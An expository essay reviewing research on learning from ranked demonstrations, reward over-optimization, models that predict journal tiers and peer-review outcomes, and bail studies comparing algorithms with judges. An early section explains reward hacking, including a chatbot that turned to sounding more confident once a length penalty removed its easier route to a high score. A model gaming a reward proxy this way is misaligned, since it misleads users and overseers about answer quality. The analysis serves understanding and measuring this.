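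*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown et al., 2019) introduced T-REX, a method from research on robots and games that uses several imperfect demonstrations of a task, ranked from worst to best. T-REX learns a reward function that gives higher totals to higher-ranked demonstrations. An agent then practices the task to earn as much of that reward as it can.

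Suppose four recordings show a simulated robot running 1, 2, 3 and 4 meters before it falls. A copy of the best recording would run about 4 meters. If the recordings are ranked from worst to best, a reward function that fits the ranking might increase with distance, and an agent trained to maximize it could run 8 meters. Earlier methods inferred a reward that made the demonstrations look optimal, so they would have treated falling after 4 meters as the goal.

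A follow-up, *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019), shows that an agent can beat the demonstrator if the error in the learned reward is small enough. It also points out that an agent can learn from a ranking what to avoid as well as what to do. Recorded decisions provide a crude ranking, with everything accepted in a round above everything rejected, so there is reason to keep the rejections in the training data.

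The robot example works because "farther is better" remains true beyond 4 meters. If the data had instead been rankings of essays of 100, 200, 300 and 400 words, and the longer ones were better because they explained more, the same reasoning would imply that a 10,000-word essay is better still, even if the extra words explained nothing.

### When the search finds the score's mistakes

Choosing the highest-scoring candidate from many favors good candidates, but also ones that the score overrates. Suppose the quality of candidates follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score measures quality perfectly, except that one candidate in 1,000 contains a trick that adds 6 points to its score. The table shows the average true quality of the highest-scoring candidate.

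| Candidates searched | Quality with a perfect score | Quality with the flawed score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.4 |

This score would look almost perfect in a test on randomly chosen candidates, because it is correct for 999 of every 1,000. But a search through 1,000 candidates has a 63% chance of finding at least one with the trick, and a candidate with the trick is then nearly always selected.

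Researchers call this over-optimization or reward hacking. Aouad and colleagues build on a 2023 study by Gao and colleagues, who found that true reward first rises as a search gets more intense and then levels off or falls. They measure intensity by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, *K*, which expresses how far the selected items differ from ordinary ones. For the best of *N* candidates, the usual formula is

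K = log N − (N − 1)/N

so choosing the best of 100 gives a *K* of 3.6 and the best of 8,192 gives 8.0. If true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation *s*, Aouad and colleagues prove that

average gain ≤ s × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here *M* is the number of comparisons in the training data, and *p* is the share of all items that are relevant to a given question. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. With 300,000 comparisons and *p* at 0.001, the second term is 6.4, and *K* reaches that value at about 1,600 candidates. A longer search can't raise the limit, and it is more likely to pick a candidate that the score overrates. A rule of thumb is therefore to let *K* grow with the logarithm of *pM*, so that ten times as many comparisons justify searching about ten times as many candidates.

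Picking 10 people from 200 applicants is a mild search by this standard. The search becomes more intense if applicants learn what the score rewards and rewrite their applications to suit it, because together they may try thousands of variations.

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) cites a study in which averaging several reward models reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because the models often shared the same errors. Similarly, a vote among recruiters does not correct the errors they share.

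Removing a known bias from a reward model's score can lead a chatbot trained on that score to exploit another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small chatbot to earn a high score from a reward model and subtracted points for long replies. The replies got shorter, but the chatbot also began to express more confidence, which could still raise its score once length no longer did. It answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly, though its results on a multiple-choice test did not change. Confidence and accuracy did not change in training without the length penalty, so the penalty caused the shift.

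Tests on existing replies can't detect this problem. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a successful correction, a shift to another bias and an overcorrection can all give identical results on such data, even if the tester knows the true reward of every reply. The differences appear only in replies the chatbot produces after training on the corrected score. They surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported the evidence needed to show that a correction had worked. They recommend first using the corrected score to train the chatbot or select its replies, then checking the new replies for accuracy, length, confidence and flattery together.

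## Do models trained on editors' decisions judge research better than editors?

A model that scores research proposals needs examples of stronger and weaker ones, and academic journals have been sorting research for decades. Gong and colleagues trained language models on journals' past decisions in eight social sciences, and their best management model outscored a panel of journal editors. Their results are good evidence that a model can predict a field's decisions better than the field's editors can, but much weaker evidence that it can tell which research is better.

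### From article to pitch

For each field, Gong and colleagues sorted journals into four tiers: exceptional, strong, fair and limited. In management they placed 19 journals themselves, with the *Academy of Management Journal* at the top and the *Journal of Managerial Psychology* at the bottom. In the other fields they asked experts to nominate journals, then checked the nominations against citation figures and published rankings.

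A language model then turned each article into a pitch of 120 to 150 words, with the research question, approach and claimed contribution but not the results, authors or journal. One pitch was for an experiment on whether listing video gaming on a résumé affects how employers see an applicant. The researchers further trained, or fine-tuned, smaller language models to predict a journal's tier from the pitch. They had 4,479 training examples in management and about 2,100 to 5,600 in each of the other fields.

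The test pitches came from articles published after June 2025, with equal numbers from each tier, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The table compares the best fine-tuned model in each field with the best model not trained on these labels.

| Field | Best fine-tuned model | Best untuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 85.5% | 33.5% |
| Economics | 69.5% | 44.5% |
| Communication | 67.5% | 31.5% |
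| Sociology | 65.5% | 31.9% |
| Management | 59.2% | 38.8% |
| Political science | 58.5% | 35.0% |
| Business and finance | 55.5% | 33.5% |
| Public administration | 55.0% | 30.0% |

Gong and colleagues fine-tuned the same three models in every field. The fine-tuned model beat its untuned version in all 24 cases, by an average of 35 percentage points. Training cost about $80 in fees and took 72 hours on a graphics processor.

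### Editors against models

Only the management test included human raters, who judged 120 pitches, 30 from each tier. The 48 experts, all journal editors or editorial board members, rated eight pitches each, which gave about three ratings per pitch. The 174 junior researchers gave about 21 per pitch. Gong and colleagues also tested 11 leading language models from March 2026 without fine-tuning them.

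| Who or what judged the pitches | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Best fine-tuned model | 59.2% |
| Three other fine-tuned models | 55.0% to 58.3% |
| Majority vote of the experts | 41.6% |
| Majority vote of the junior researchers | 40.8% |
| Average expert | 36.2% |
| Average junior researcher | 31.7% |
| Average untuned leading model | 31.1% |
| Guessing | 25% |

Gong and colleagues left 31 of the 120 pitches out of the experts' majority score because the experts' votes were tied. Those ties don't explain the gap between the experts and the models, because on the other 89 pitches, two fine-tuned models combined were right 62.9% of the time, compared with 41.6% for the experts' majority vote.

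Each pitch had only three expert ratings, so a larger panel might have done better. Among junior researchers, the majority was right 36.1% of the time in simulated panels as small as the experts' and 40.8% of the time in the full panel, so nearly seven times as many ratings added less than five percentage points. A larger expert panel would probably have improved too, but it would have needed a much larger gain to match the models.

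The experts still knew things that the models didn't. Across the 89 pitches, the experts' majority was almost as accurate on those the combined models got wrong (13 of 33, or 39%) as on those the models got right (24 of 56, or 43%). Someone who always knew whether to believe the experts or the models would have been right 77.5% of the time, but Gong and colleagues present this only as an upper limit, because they have no rule for choosing between the two.

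### Agreeing on the order but not on the tier

The experts agreed on a pitch's tier only slightly more often than they would by chance. Fleiss' kappa, a common measure of agreement, is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. The experts' kappa was 0.047. If they used all four tiers equally often, two experts would agree on about 29% of pitches, compared with 25% by chance. Low agreement is normal in peer review. Gong and colleagues cite a 2010 meta-analysis of 48 studies in which the average kappa was 0.17.

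The experts scored 0.307 on a second measure of agreement, Krippendorff's alpha, which gives partial credit for near misses. They roughly agreed on which pitches were better, but drew the lines between tiers in different places.

The four-tier test heavily penalizes ratings that are consistently too harsh. Suppose an editor puts all 120 pitches in the right order but rates each one a tier too low. The 30 pitches in the limited tier are still rated correctly because there is no lower tier, but the other 90 are wrong. The editor scores 25%, the same as guessing.

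Many of the untuned language models also used the scale badly. Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in a single tier, and six of the 11 models never used the lowest tier. But when Gong and colleagues had several of the untuned models choose between two pitches, the models picked the one from the higher tier 74% to 79% of the time. A fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1 chose correctly in 84.3% of the 300 pairs, compared with 76.0% before fine-tuning.

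Fine-tuning therefore added about 8 points on pairs, but more than 30 points on the four-tier test for the three smaller models. Much of the gain on the four-tier test probably came from learning where the lines between tiers fall. The experts didn't take the test with pairs, so nobody knows how much of their deficit comes from not knowing those lines. A journal that only wants to rank its submissions would care more about their order than about the lines between tiers.

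### Confidence, shorter pitches and older decisions

The models tended to be right more often when they were more confident. Across the eight fields, the most confident 10% of their predictions were right 94.6% of the time on average, ranging from 81.7% in political science to 100% in psychology. Neither the experts' confidence in their ratings nor their familiarity with the topic predicted whether they were right.

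A model can be more confident when it is right and still be far too confident overall. In management, Qwen3-4B scored best, but its confidence was off by an average of 36 percentage points. Editors could use its confidence to help sort pitches, but not as the literal chance that it is right.

Gong and colleagues also shortened the pitches to 40–60 words. GPT-4.1's score fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, but the smaller GPT-4.1-nano's score fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. The smaller model had scored slightly higher on full pitches, but most of what it had learned depended on details or wording missing from the short versions.

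Another model was trained only on papers published between 2015 and 2020. It scored 46.7% on the new pitches, versus 58.3% when trained on recent papers, and it rated about 50% too many pitches as exceptional. Gong and colleagues think top journals have become harder to get into as submissions have grown. They also stress that this model beat the experts' majority vote, but with so few pitches, its five-point lead could easily be luck.

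Having a model explain its judgment in words didn't help. One rewarded for reasoning its way to the correct tier reached only 40.3%. The researchers think this suggests that a field's standards are easier to learn from examples than to spell out.

### Learning which topics go where

A model could do well on this test by learning which topics each tier publishes. In psychology, the field in which the models did best, the bottom tier includes *Psychology of Religion and Spirituality* and the *Journal of Reproductive and Infant Psychology*. A pitch about prayer or newborn babies is therefore likely to come from the bottom tier, however good the idea is. Two of the four journals in the top tier mainly publish reviews of earlier research, and a pitch may also reveal that its paper is a review.

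The results in economics fit this explanation. When the best model put a pitch in the fair tier, which includes journals of economic history and population economics, it was right 97% of the time. It was right 91% of the time for the limited tier, which includes journals of agricultural and cultural economics. But it correctly classified only 46% of the pitches from the five most prestigious journals and put most of the rest in the strong tier. The model was much better at telling specialist journals from general ones than at telling the best general journals from the next best, where topic is less of a clue.

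Surface cues could explain the results. Gong and colleagues argue that they can't, because untuned models score close to chance even though their training data probably included information about journal rankings. But the prompt asks about a pitch's scholarly contribution and doesn't name any journals, so it wouldn't lead an untuned model to mark down a pitch for being about religion, whereas training on thousands of examples could teach a model to do so.

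Most of what the management models learned was specific to management. On pitches from the other seven fields, they averaged between 32% and 38%, about the same as untuned models. This could be because the models learned topics, or because each field has its own standards of good work. Comparing pitches on the same topic from different tiers would help separate the two explanations.

### An answer key written by the journals

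The models were trained on the same kind of label that Gong and colleagues used to score the test. The survey, however, asked the experts to rate the quality of each idea, not to guess where it had appeared. An editor who thinks that top journals overrate a fashionable theory would rate pitches that use it lower, and would lose a point each time. Suppose the journals had put 20 of 100 papers in the wrong tier. An editor who judged all 100 correctly would score 80%, while a model that had learned the journals' mistakes could score 100%.

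The journals' editors and reviewers read full papers, including the results, whereas the experts read only a one-paragraph pitch for each paper. The median expert spent about 15 minutes on the whole survey. A modest idea can reach a top journal because the authors carried it out very well, which nobody could tell from the pitch. A paper's tier also depends on where the authors submitted it, and the data exclude papers that no journal accepted.

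Gong and colleagues treat the tier only as a proxy and accept that even a perfect judge of ideas would not match the tiers exactly. They argue that the comparison between people and models is still fair because this affects both equally. That is true of noise but not of a bias that the journals share, because a model trained on their decisions can learn the bias and score higher for it, while an independent judge would lose points.

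In the experiment, the models predicted journals' decisions better than editors did when both were given the same short text. The experiment didn't test whether the models would choose better research, because its only measure of quality was the journals' decisions. Predicting those decisions is still an achievement, since they combine many reviewers' judgments.

Gong and colleagues suggest that journals let the model sort the papers it is confident about and leave the uncertain ones to people, rather than use it to replace peer review. But the model will tend to be most confident about papers that fit the journals' past habits. The researchers warn that it may inherit a preference for incremental work over novel work. If so, some of the papers it rejects most confidently would be the ones that most needed a human reader.

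### Citations and recommendations

Other researchers have used training targets that depend less on editors. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong and colleagues (2026) treated citations as feedback from the scientific community. According to Gong and colleagues, Tong's team used the citation counts of accepted papers to reward a model during training. Citations are closer to an outcome label than editors' decisions are, because they reflect what other researchers did with a paper after it appeared.

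Gong and colleagues object that citations take years to accumulate and depend on the authors' connections and the journal's prestige. Suppose two papers are equally good, but the one in the more famous journal gets 60 citations and the other gets 20. A model trained on citation counts would learn to score the famous journal's papers higher. The objection is fair, but it also applies to journal tiers, because they rank journals by prestige.

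Comparing papers from the same journal avoids much of this problem. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for post-publication peer review*, used H1 Connect, a website where biomedical experts recommend published articles. They took 4,994 articles recommended by at least three experts and, from the same journal issues, 4,538 recommended by none. After fine-tuning, the best model told the two groups apart with over 80% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing.

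This is better evidence than the journal tiers that a paper's text contains signs of what experts value, because prestige can't explain most of the difference. But the group without recommendations excluded *Science*, *Nature* and five other multidisciplinary journals. If the recommended group included articles from them, the model could have learned to recognize those journals' style.

The models did much worse at predicting whether an expert had rated an article good, very good or exceptional. Their accuracy stayed below 50%, compared with 33% for guessing. Only one expert rated each of these articles, so the labels were noisier than those based on agreement among three experts, and the distinctions were also finer.

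### Predicting how long a review will take

High accuracy may be weak evidence that a model judges research well if the model can see other people's judgments. In *FirstPass*, Singh, Luitel and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 3,668 papers in *Nature Communications*, a journal that publishes its peer reviews, to predict whether a paper went through two rounds of review or more than two. The model was right 80.5% of the time, compared with 65.4% for always answering "two".

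The model's input included the reviewers' reports and the authors' replies as well as the paper. If a reviewer repeats a complaint in the second round, a third round is likely, and a reader can predict that without judging the research. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the model may rely on phrases such as "major revision required". They haven't tested it on the manuscript alone, which is all an author has before submitting.

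Training on editorial outcomes may not have added much. The same language model did almost as well without fine-tuning, and the difference was not statistically significant. Every paper in the data was eventually accepted, so the number of review rounds can't show what separates publishable work from work the journal rejected. Extra rounds can come from a slow or fussy reviewer as well as from serious flaws.

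### Soundness and importance

Reviewers' scores for particular qualities are more specific than a decision to publish. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the soundness scores that reviewers gave to papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. They reconstructed 1,099 research proposals from the papers, leaving out the results, and asked 12 language models whether each proposal's experiments could properly test its hypothesis. None of the models had been trained on the reviewers' scores.

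The models approved 74.0% of the proposals that reviewers had considered unsound. When the researchers told them to reject anything that wasn't clearly strong, this fell to 19.9%, but the share of sound proposals they approved also fell, from 91.8% to 36.2%. Averaging the accuracy on sound and unsound proposals gives 59% with the first instruction and 58% with the second, so on average the stricter instruction didn't make the models better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones.

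The reviewers had seen the results, which might have made this test unfair to the models. Ho and colleagues therefore had machine learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the same text that the models saw. The models still approved 64.8% of the proposals that these experts considered unsound. However, the models could detect serious flaws. When Ho and colleagues changed 100 sound proposals so that the experiments badly mismatched the hypotheses, GPT-5.4's approval rate dropped from 77% to 1%.

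A model's assessment of a finance paper's soundness, but not of its importance, predicted whether a top finance journal would publish it. Lu, Luo and Yu (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, had GPT-4o referee papers from 2024 finance conferences, then checked which ones the top three finance journals published within two years. The model's training data ended before the conferences, so it could not have included the outcomes.

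GPT-4o gave almost every paper a similar overall score, with an average of 81.9 out of 100 and a standard deviation of only 2.4. Even so, after accounting for the authors' reputation, a paper that scored one standard deviation higher was 44% more likely to get into a top journal, with a chance of about 9.4% instead of 6.5%.

The model's scores for correctness and clear writing helped predict publication, but its scores for originality and significance did not, even after the researchers had it read a guide for referees that stresses importance. Lu and colleagues found the same pattern with GPT-5, and with GPT-4o on 41 accounting papers. They conclude that journals can use a model for the technical check but should have people judge a paper's contribution.

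That conclusion is plausible, but the data don't fully support it. Only about 18 of the 276 finance papers in the analysis (6.5%) reached a top journal, so the analysis could have missed a modest link between importance and publication. Conference organizers had also already selected these papers, which probably removed many with unimportant questions. In management, untuned models given only the research ideas could usually pick the one from the better journal, so their choices partly reflect what editors value. GPT-4o and GPT-5 also had not been trained on finance editors' decisions, and such training might teach them what those editors consider important.

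### Researchers' judgments of safety proposals

A test can use individual researchers' opinions when journal decisions aren't available. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well language models predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals, with four reading each one. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

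Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of others only 53% of the time. When a researcher was strongly confident in a preference after a discussion, it matched that of people outside the discussion 68% of the time. In 17% of the disagreements Baig and colleagues analyzed, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. A conversation can fix these mistakes. But 23% of the disagreements came from different expectations about what would work, and 21% from different views on how much importance, novelty and feasibility should count.

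The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. Each label comes from one researcher who was strongly confident and had scored them at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores agreed with these labels an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and all the others were too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing. With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about 10 percentage points in either direction.

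Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, so it must have done badly on the other 18, whose proposals answered the same question. The models' explanations suggest this was because the models often chose the proposal that answered the question more directly, although both they and the researchers had been instructed not to focus on that.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on this test, even though they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with researchers.

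These results don't contradict the ones from management, because none of the models in TASTE had been trained on researchers' preferences. Models also did poorly at naming journal tiers until they were fine-tuned. Baig and colleagues did try putting examples of researchers' judgments in the prompt, which helped some models but not others. The models often used the examples to infer which techniques a particular researcher liked.

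The two studies also differed in what people had to predict. In TASTE, researchers were better than models at matching one colleague's opinion, while in management, fine-tuned models were better than editors at matching the combined decisions of many people over several years. A fair test of training on safety researchers' judgments would need far more judgments than TASTE collected, since Gong and colleagues had more than 2,000 examples even in their smallest field.

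## How can a claim to beat the decision-makers be tested?

A model's agreement with past decisions can't show that it is better than the people who made them, and a firm doesn't know how the applicants it rejected would have done. A test therefore needs some way to find or estimate outcomes for people the model would choose but the decision-makers rejected.

Much of the research on this problem concerns bail. A bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The judge is legally required to base this decision on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released, so the criterion for a good decision is clearer than in hiring.

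### Comparing only the selected cases

The simplest test uses only people whom the judges released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a model to predict which defendants in New York City would fail to appear in court. Given one released defendant who failed to appear and one who didn't, the model rated the first as riskier 71% of the time. This doesn't show that the model could improve on the judges, because even a poor model could help judges who released people at random, and no model could help judges who already ranked defendants perfectly.

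The riskiest cases are more revealing. The judges released 48.5% of the 1% of defendants whom the model rated riskiest, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear, compared with about 15% of all released defendants. The judges may have underestimated the risk, or they may have known about it and released these people anyway because they were reluctant to jail anyone. Data on released defendants alone can't show which explanation is correct.

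### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Differences in strictness between judges help separate the two. Suppose a court randomly assigns 1,000 defendants to a lenient judge and 1,000 to a strict one.

| Who decides | Released | Failed to appear |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 900 | 135 |
| Strict judge | 800 | 112 |
| Lenient judge, then the model jails 100 more | 800 | 85 |

The model would jail the 100 people it rates riskiest among the 900 whom the lenient judge released, and 50 of those 100 failed to appear. That would leave 800 people free, as many as the strict judge released, but with 85 failures instead of 112. These outcomes are all known because the lenient judge released all 900 people. Jailing 100 of them at random would have left 120 failures, so the strict judge did better than chance but much worse than the model.

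The comparison assumes that lenient and strict judges are equally good at noticing risks that aren't in the record. If the lenient judge were unusually perceptive, the 900 would be unusually safe, and the model would look better than it is. The comparison also tests the model only as a way to jail more people. It can't show whether the model could safely release people whom even lenient judges jail.

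### The New York bail study

Kleinberg and colleagues applied this design to arrests in New York City between November 2008 and November 2013. Judges made release decisions in 758,027 of these cases. They set some cases aside for a final check, trained their model on 443,751 others and tested it on 110,938. The model combines many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the trees before it. It used the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, including earlier failures to appear, but not race.

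Which judge hears a case in New York depends mostly on who is working that day. Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges who worked in the same courthouse at similar times and sorted them into five groups by leniency. The most lenient group released 82.9% of defendants.

The table, based on Kleinberg and colleagues' 2017 working paper, shows how much each stricter group reduced failures to appear compared with the most lenient group. The last two columns show the reductions two models would have achieved by jailing the same number of extra people, chosen from those the most lenient group released.

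| Group of judges | Extra defendants jailed | Reduction by the judges | By a model of defendants' risk | By a model of judges' decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second most lenient | 6.6 points | 9.9% | 20.1% | 13.4% |
| Third | 9.6 points | 13.7% | 26.9% | 18.8% |
| Fourth | 13.5 points | 20.6% | 34.9% | 25.4% |
| Strictest | 22.3 points | 30.7% | 49.8% | 39.9% |

The model of defendants' risk did much better than every group. All the extra defendants the second group jailed could have come from the riskiest 12%, but only a third did.

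The researchers tested whether the most lenient judges were unusually good at screening out hidden risks. They trained a model only on defendants those judges had released, then used it to predict how often defendants released by the stricter groups of judges would fail to appear. If the lenient judges had been better at screening, the stricter judges' defendants would have failed to appear more often than predicted, but the predictions were about right.

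The study's best-known figures come from a simulation in which the model decides every case. If it released as many people as the judges did, failures to appear would fall by 24.7%. If it allowed as many failures to appear as the judges did, the number of people in jail would fall by 41.9%. Kleinberg and colleagues call the first figure a reduction in crime, but in the New York data it is a reduction in missed court dates. In a similar simulation of 151,461 felony cases from 40 large urban counties, which also counted re-arrests, the corresponding reductions were 18.8% and 24.5%.

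### A model of the judges' own decisions

The last column of the table shows the results of testing whether a model can beat the people it copies. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second model on judges' past decisions to predict whether a judge would release a defendant, without using data on who failed to appear. They then simulated jailing the defendants whom the model predicted judges were most likely to jail.

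The model of the judges' decisions beat the judges in all four comparisons. Its improvement over them was between a third and a half of the improvement from training on defendants' behavior. A model of the judges' decisions also did better than the judges in the national data.

The judges had all the information the copy had, plus details such as how defendants dressed and behaved in court. If they had used this extra information well, a model without it should have done worse. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that the judges treated noise as useful information. They suggest that judges may give too much weight to vivid details such as a defendant's appearance, or may decide differently depending on their mood. The data can't separate these explanations. Some of what the judges noticed may also have been useful, but not enough to make up for the noise.

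The copy learned from many judges, so part of its advantage could come from averaging their decisions. The researchers therefore trained separate models on individual judges who had each heard at least 5,000 cases. These models also did better than the stricter groups, so averaging is unlikely to explain the whole gain. But this test compares a model of one judge with the results of other judges, so it doesn't show that every judge would do worse than a model of their own decisions.

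### What if the judges know more?

In the simulation where the model decides every case, it releases some people whom the judges jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues assumed that these people would behave like similar defendants whom the judges had released. This assumption could be badly wrong. If judges jail young men with gang tattoos and the record doesn't mention tattoos, the young men in jail are more dangerous than released young men with similar records.

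A more cautious method replaces the assumption with a range. Suppose 100 defendants with the same cues go to lenient judges, who release 80, and 8 of those fail to appear. Anywhere from none to all of the other 20 might have failed to appear if released, so the total for all 100 would be between 8 and 28. Another 100 defendants with the same cues go to a strict judge, who releases 50, and 4 of those fail to appear. If judges are assigned at random, about 8 to 28 of this second group would also fail to appear if all were released. Subtracting the 4 who did leaves about 4 to 24 among the 50 the strict judge jailed. Without the data from the lenient judges, that range would be 0 to 50.

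Kleinberg and colleagues' harshest assumption was that everyone the most lenient judges jailed would have failed to appear. Even then, the model outperformed the judges. The working paper reports 14.4% fewer failures to appear or 18.5% fewer people in jail, though the rates listed beside those percentages imply reductions of only about 7.5% and 11%.

### What if the judges want something else?

A judge might release a risky defendant who has small children at home. A model that predicts only failures to appear could beat the judge on that criterion while doing worse on something else the judge cares about. The problem is even bigger in hiring, where employers want many things from the same person.

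Kleinberg and colleagues also checked the model's effect on serious crime and on the racial makeup of the jail population. At the judges' release rate, the model trained on failures to appear also reduced re-arrests for murder, rape and robbery by 13.3%. It slightly raised the share of black and Hispanic people among those in jail, from 88.9% to 90.1%. Forcing the model to jail no more people from either group than the judges did barely reduced its benefit, and failures to appear still fell by 24.6%.

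Kleinberg and colleagues also cite a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia, in which eight of 16 judges, chosen at random, received guidelines based on predicted risk. Those judges' decisions moved towards the guidelines, which the researchers take as a sign that the judges' earlier decisions were not the best by their own standards. This is weak evidence, because judges may follow official guidelines they disagree with.

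*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) develops a test that allows for private information and some other aims. Suppose a judge releases some defendants with long records, and 45% of them fail to appear. If the judge predicts risk accurately, the judge must be willing to accept a risk of at least 45%. The same judge jails some defendants with short records, and the range estimated from lenient judges implies that at most 30% of them would have failed to appear. The judge must therefore be jailing some people whose risk is 30% or less. No single risk threshold is consistent with both sets of decisions, whatever the judge noticed in court.

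The judge might have a reason to treat the two groups differently, such as wanting to be lenient with young people. The test therefore compares only defendants who are alike in the characteristics the judge might care about, such as race and age. It can still wrongly find a mistake if the judge cares about something else, such as family circumstances.

Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, applied the test to the 25 New York judges with the most cases. At least 20% to 32% of them made systematic mistakes, depending on which characteristics the judges are assumed to care about. The true share could be higher because a judge can pass the test and still predict badly. The judges who failed treated low-risk and high-risk defendants too much alike. Their clearest mistakes all involved the riskiest or least risky fifth of defendants.

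These results don't support replacing even those judges completely. Under some assumptions about how harmful it is to jail people needlessly, Rambachan and Ludwig could not show that using a statistical rule to decide every case would do better than the judges, and it might do worse. Rambachan recommends using an algorithm only for the kinds of cases where the mistakes occur.

### Judges who override an algorithm

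Studying judges who see an algorithm's advice can show whether human knowledge adds anything to it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) examined 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, who decided 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or jail. The judges overrode it in 18% of all cases and in 54% of those where it recommended jail.

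The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge wouldn't look better just for being strict. The measure was the share of released defendants who missed court or were re-arrested. To estimate this share for the algorithm, the researchers needed to know how often all defendants below a given risk score would miss court or be re-arrested if released. If a judge had released all of them, their outcomes would show this directly. Where no judge had, the researchers plotted the judges' results against their release rates and extended the trend to 100%.

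Using differences between judges made the results much more precise. Without this step, the people in jail might all have behaved well or all have behaved badly if released, so the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0% to 98%. With the full method, Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% did worse and 10% did better. They also estimate that 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random.

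The 10% figure is uncertain, with a standard error of about six percentage points, but some judges seem consistently better than others. A judge's results in the first half of their cases helped predict their results in the second half. The pattern also held when the researchers gave more weight to serious crimes, so differing views about which offenses matter probably don't explain it.

Angelova and colleagues also built one model of the more skilled judges' decisions and another of the less skilled judges' decisions. The two models performed almost identically, which suggests that both groups used the recorded cues in much the same way. The less skilled judges did worse than the model of their decisions, as in New York, but the more skilled judges did better than theirs, evidently because they knew something useful that wasn't among the model's cues. Replacing every judge with a model of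 this kind would improve on most of them but do worse than a few.

In a survey, the skilled judges said they put more weight on mental health, drug use and what a defendant could afford to pay, while the less skilled judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After they handled a case in which someone on pretrial release faced a new charge for a serious violent crime, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The skilled judges showed no clear change.

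### Overriding people at random

The most reliable test is an experiment that produces the missing outcomes. In the experiment with software engineers, the company followed the algorithm's recommendation for a random half of the applicants the algorithm flagged. Random assignment makes the two halves alike on average, even in ways only the recruiters can see, so researchers can compare them without assuming anything about hidden information.

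Such an experiment is harder to run in a court, which would have to release people whom a judge considers dangerous. The experiment's results also apply only to the kinds of cases it included, and they are only as good as the criterion used to judge the decisions.

### A test score that predicted admission but not performance

Organisations that run no such experiment often compare only the people they admitted, which can make a useful cue look useless. MATS, a research fellowship in AI safety, places about 120 fellows with mentors in each cohort. MATS (2026), an unsigned analysis of its selection process, draws on internal records. One part, *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, examines a coding test that applicants took. The table shows how well the test predicted acceptance and how fellows' scores correlated with their mentors' later ratings.

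| Cohort | Applicants | Accepted | How often an accepted applicant outscored a rejected one | Fellows with ratings | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 499 | 60 | 71% | 57 | −0.11 |
| 8.0 | 894 | 72 | 70% | 70 | −0.18 |
| 9.0 | 924 | 117 | 78% | 71 | 0.02 |

With so few fellows, each correlation could be off by about 0.25 in either direction. The average across the three cohorts is about −0.09, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.23 to 0.06. Bad luck in one cohort therefore doesn't explain the result. MATS concludes that it should drop the test or give it less weight.

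But range restriction could produce the same pattern in every cohort. A correlation shrinks when the data cover only part of the range, in this case only the applicants who got in. Applicants with poor test scores had to impress the reviewers in other ways, while those with excellent scores could get in with less. Among the fellows, low scorers therefore tend to have other strengths that high scorers lack.

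Suppose performance depends equally on coding skill and research skill, plus a lot of luck, and the two skills are unrelated among applicants. The test measures coding skill perfectly, and its correlation with performance among all applicants is 0.30. If the program admits the top 10% by the sum of the two skills, the correlation among those admitted is only about 0.07. If the program instead gives coding skill twice the weight of research skill, the correlation among those admitted is almost zero, even though it is still 0.30 among all applicants.

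A cut-off can weaken a score's predictions among the applicants who pass it. In MATS's cohort 10.0, the overall application score for the main research track ranked an applicant whom mentors wanted above one they didn't want 82% of the time. MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports 68% among applicants who had already passed a cut-off based on that score.

The mentors' ratings may also be a poor criterion. Mentors rated fellows on four qualities, but the ratings mostly rose and fell together, which suggests mentors were recording a general impression. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found that all the application data explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in the three cohorts. Even those figures are probably too high, because a regression with several cues and fewer than 70 people fits some of the noise.

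The results therefore show that the test scores do little to predict which admitted fellows will get better ratings, but the test may still help in choosing among applicants. To learn more, MATS could hide the scores from reviewers for a random half of applicants, then check whether the scores predict performance among those admitted from that half.

### Questions to ask about any such claim

- What is the criterion, and does it depend on the opinions of the people whom the model is supposed to beat?
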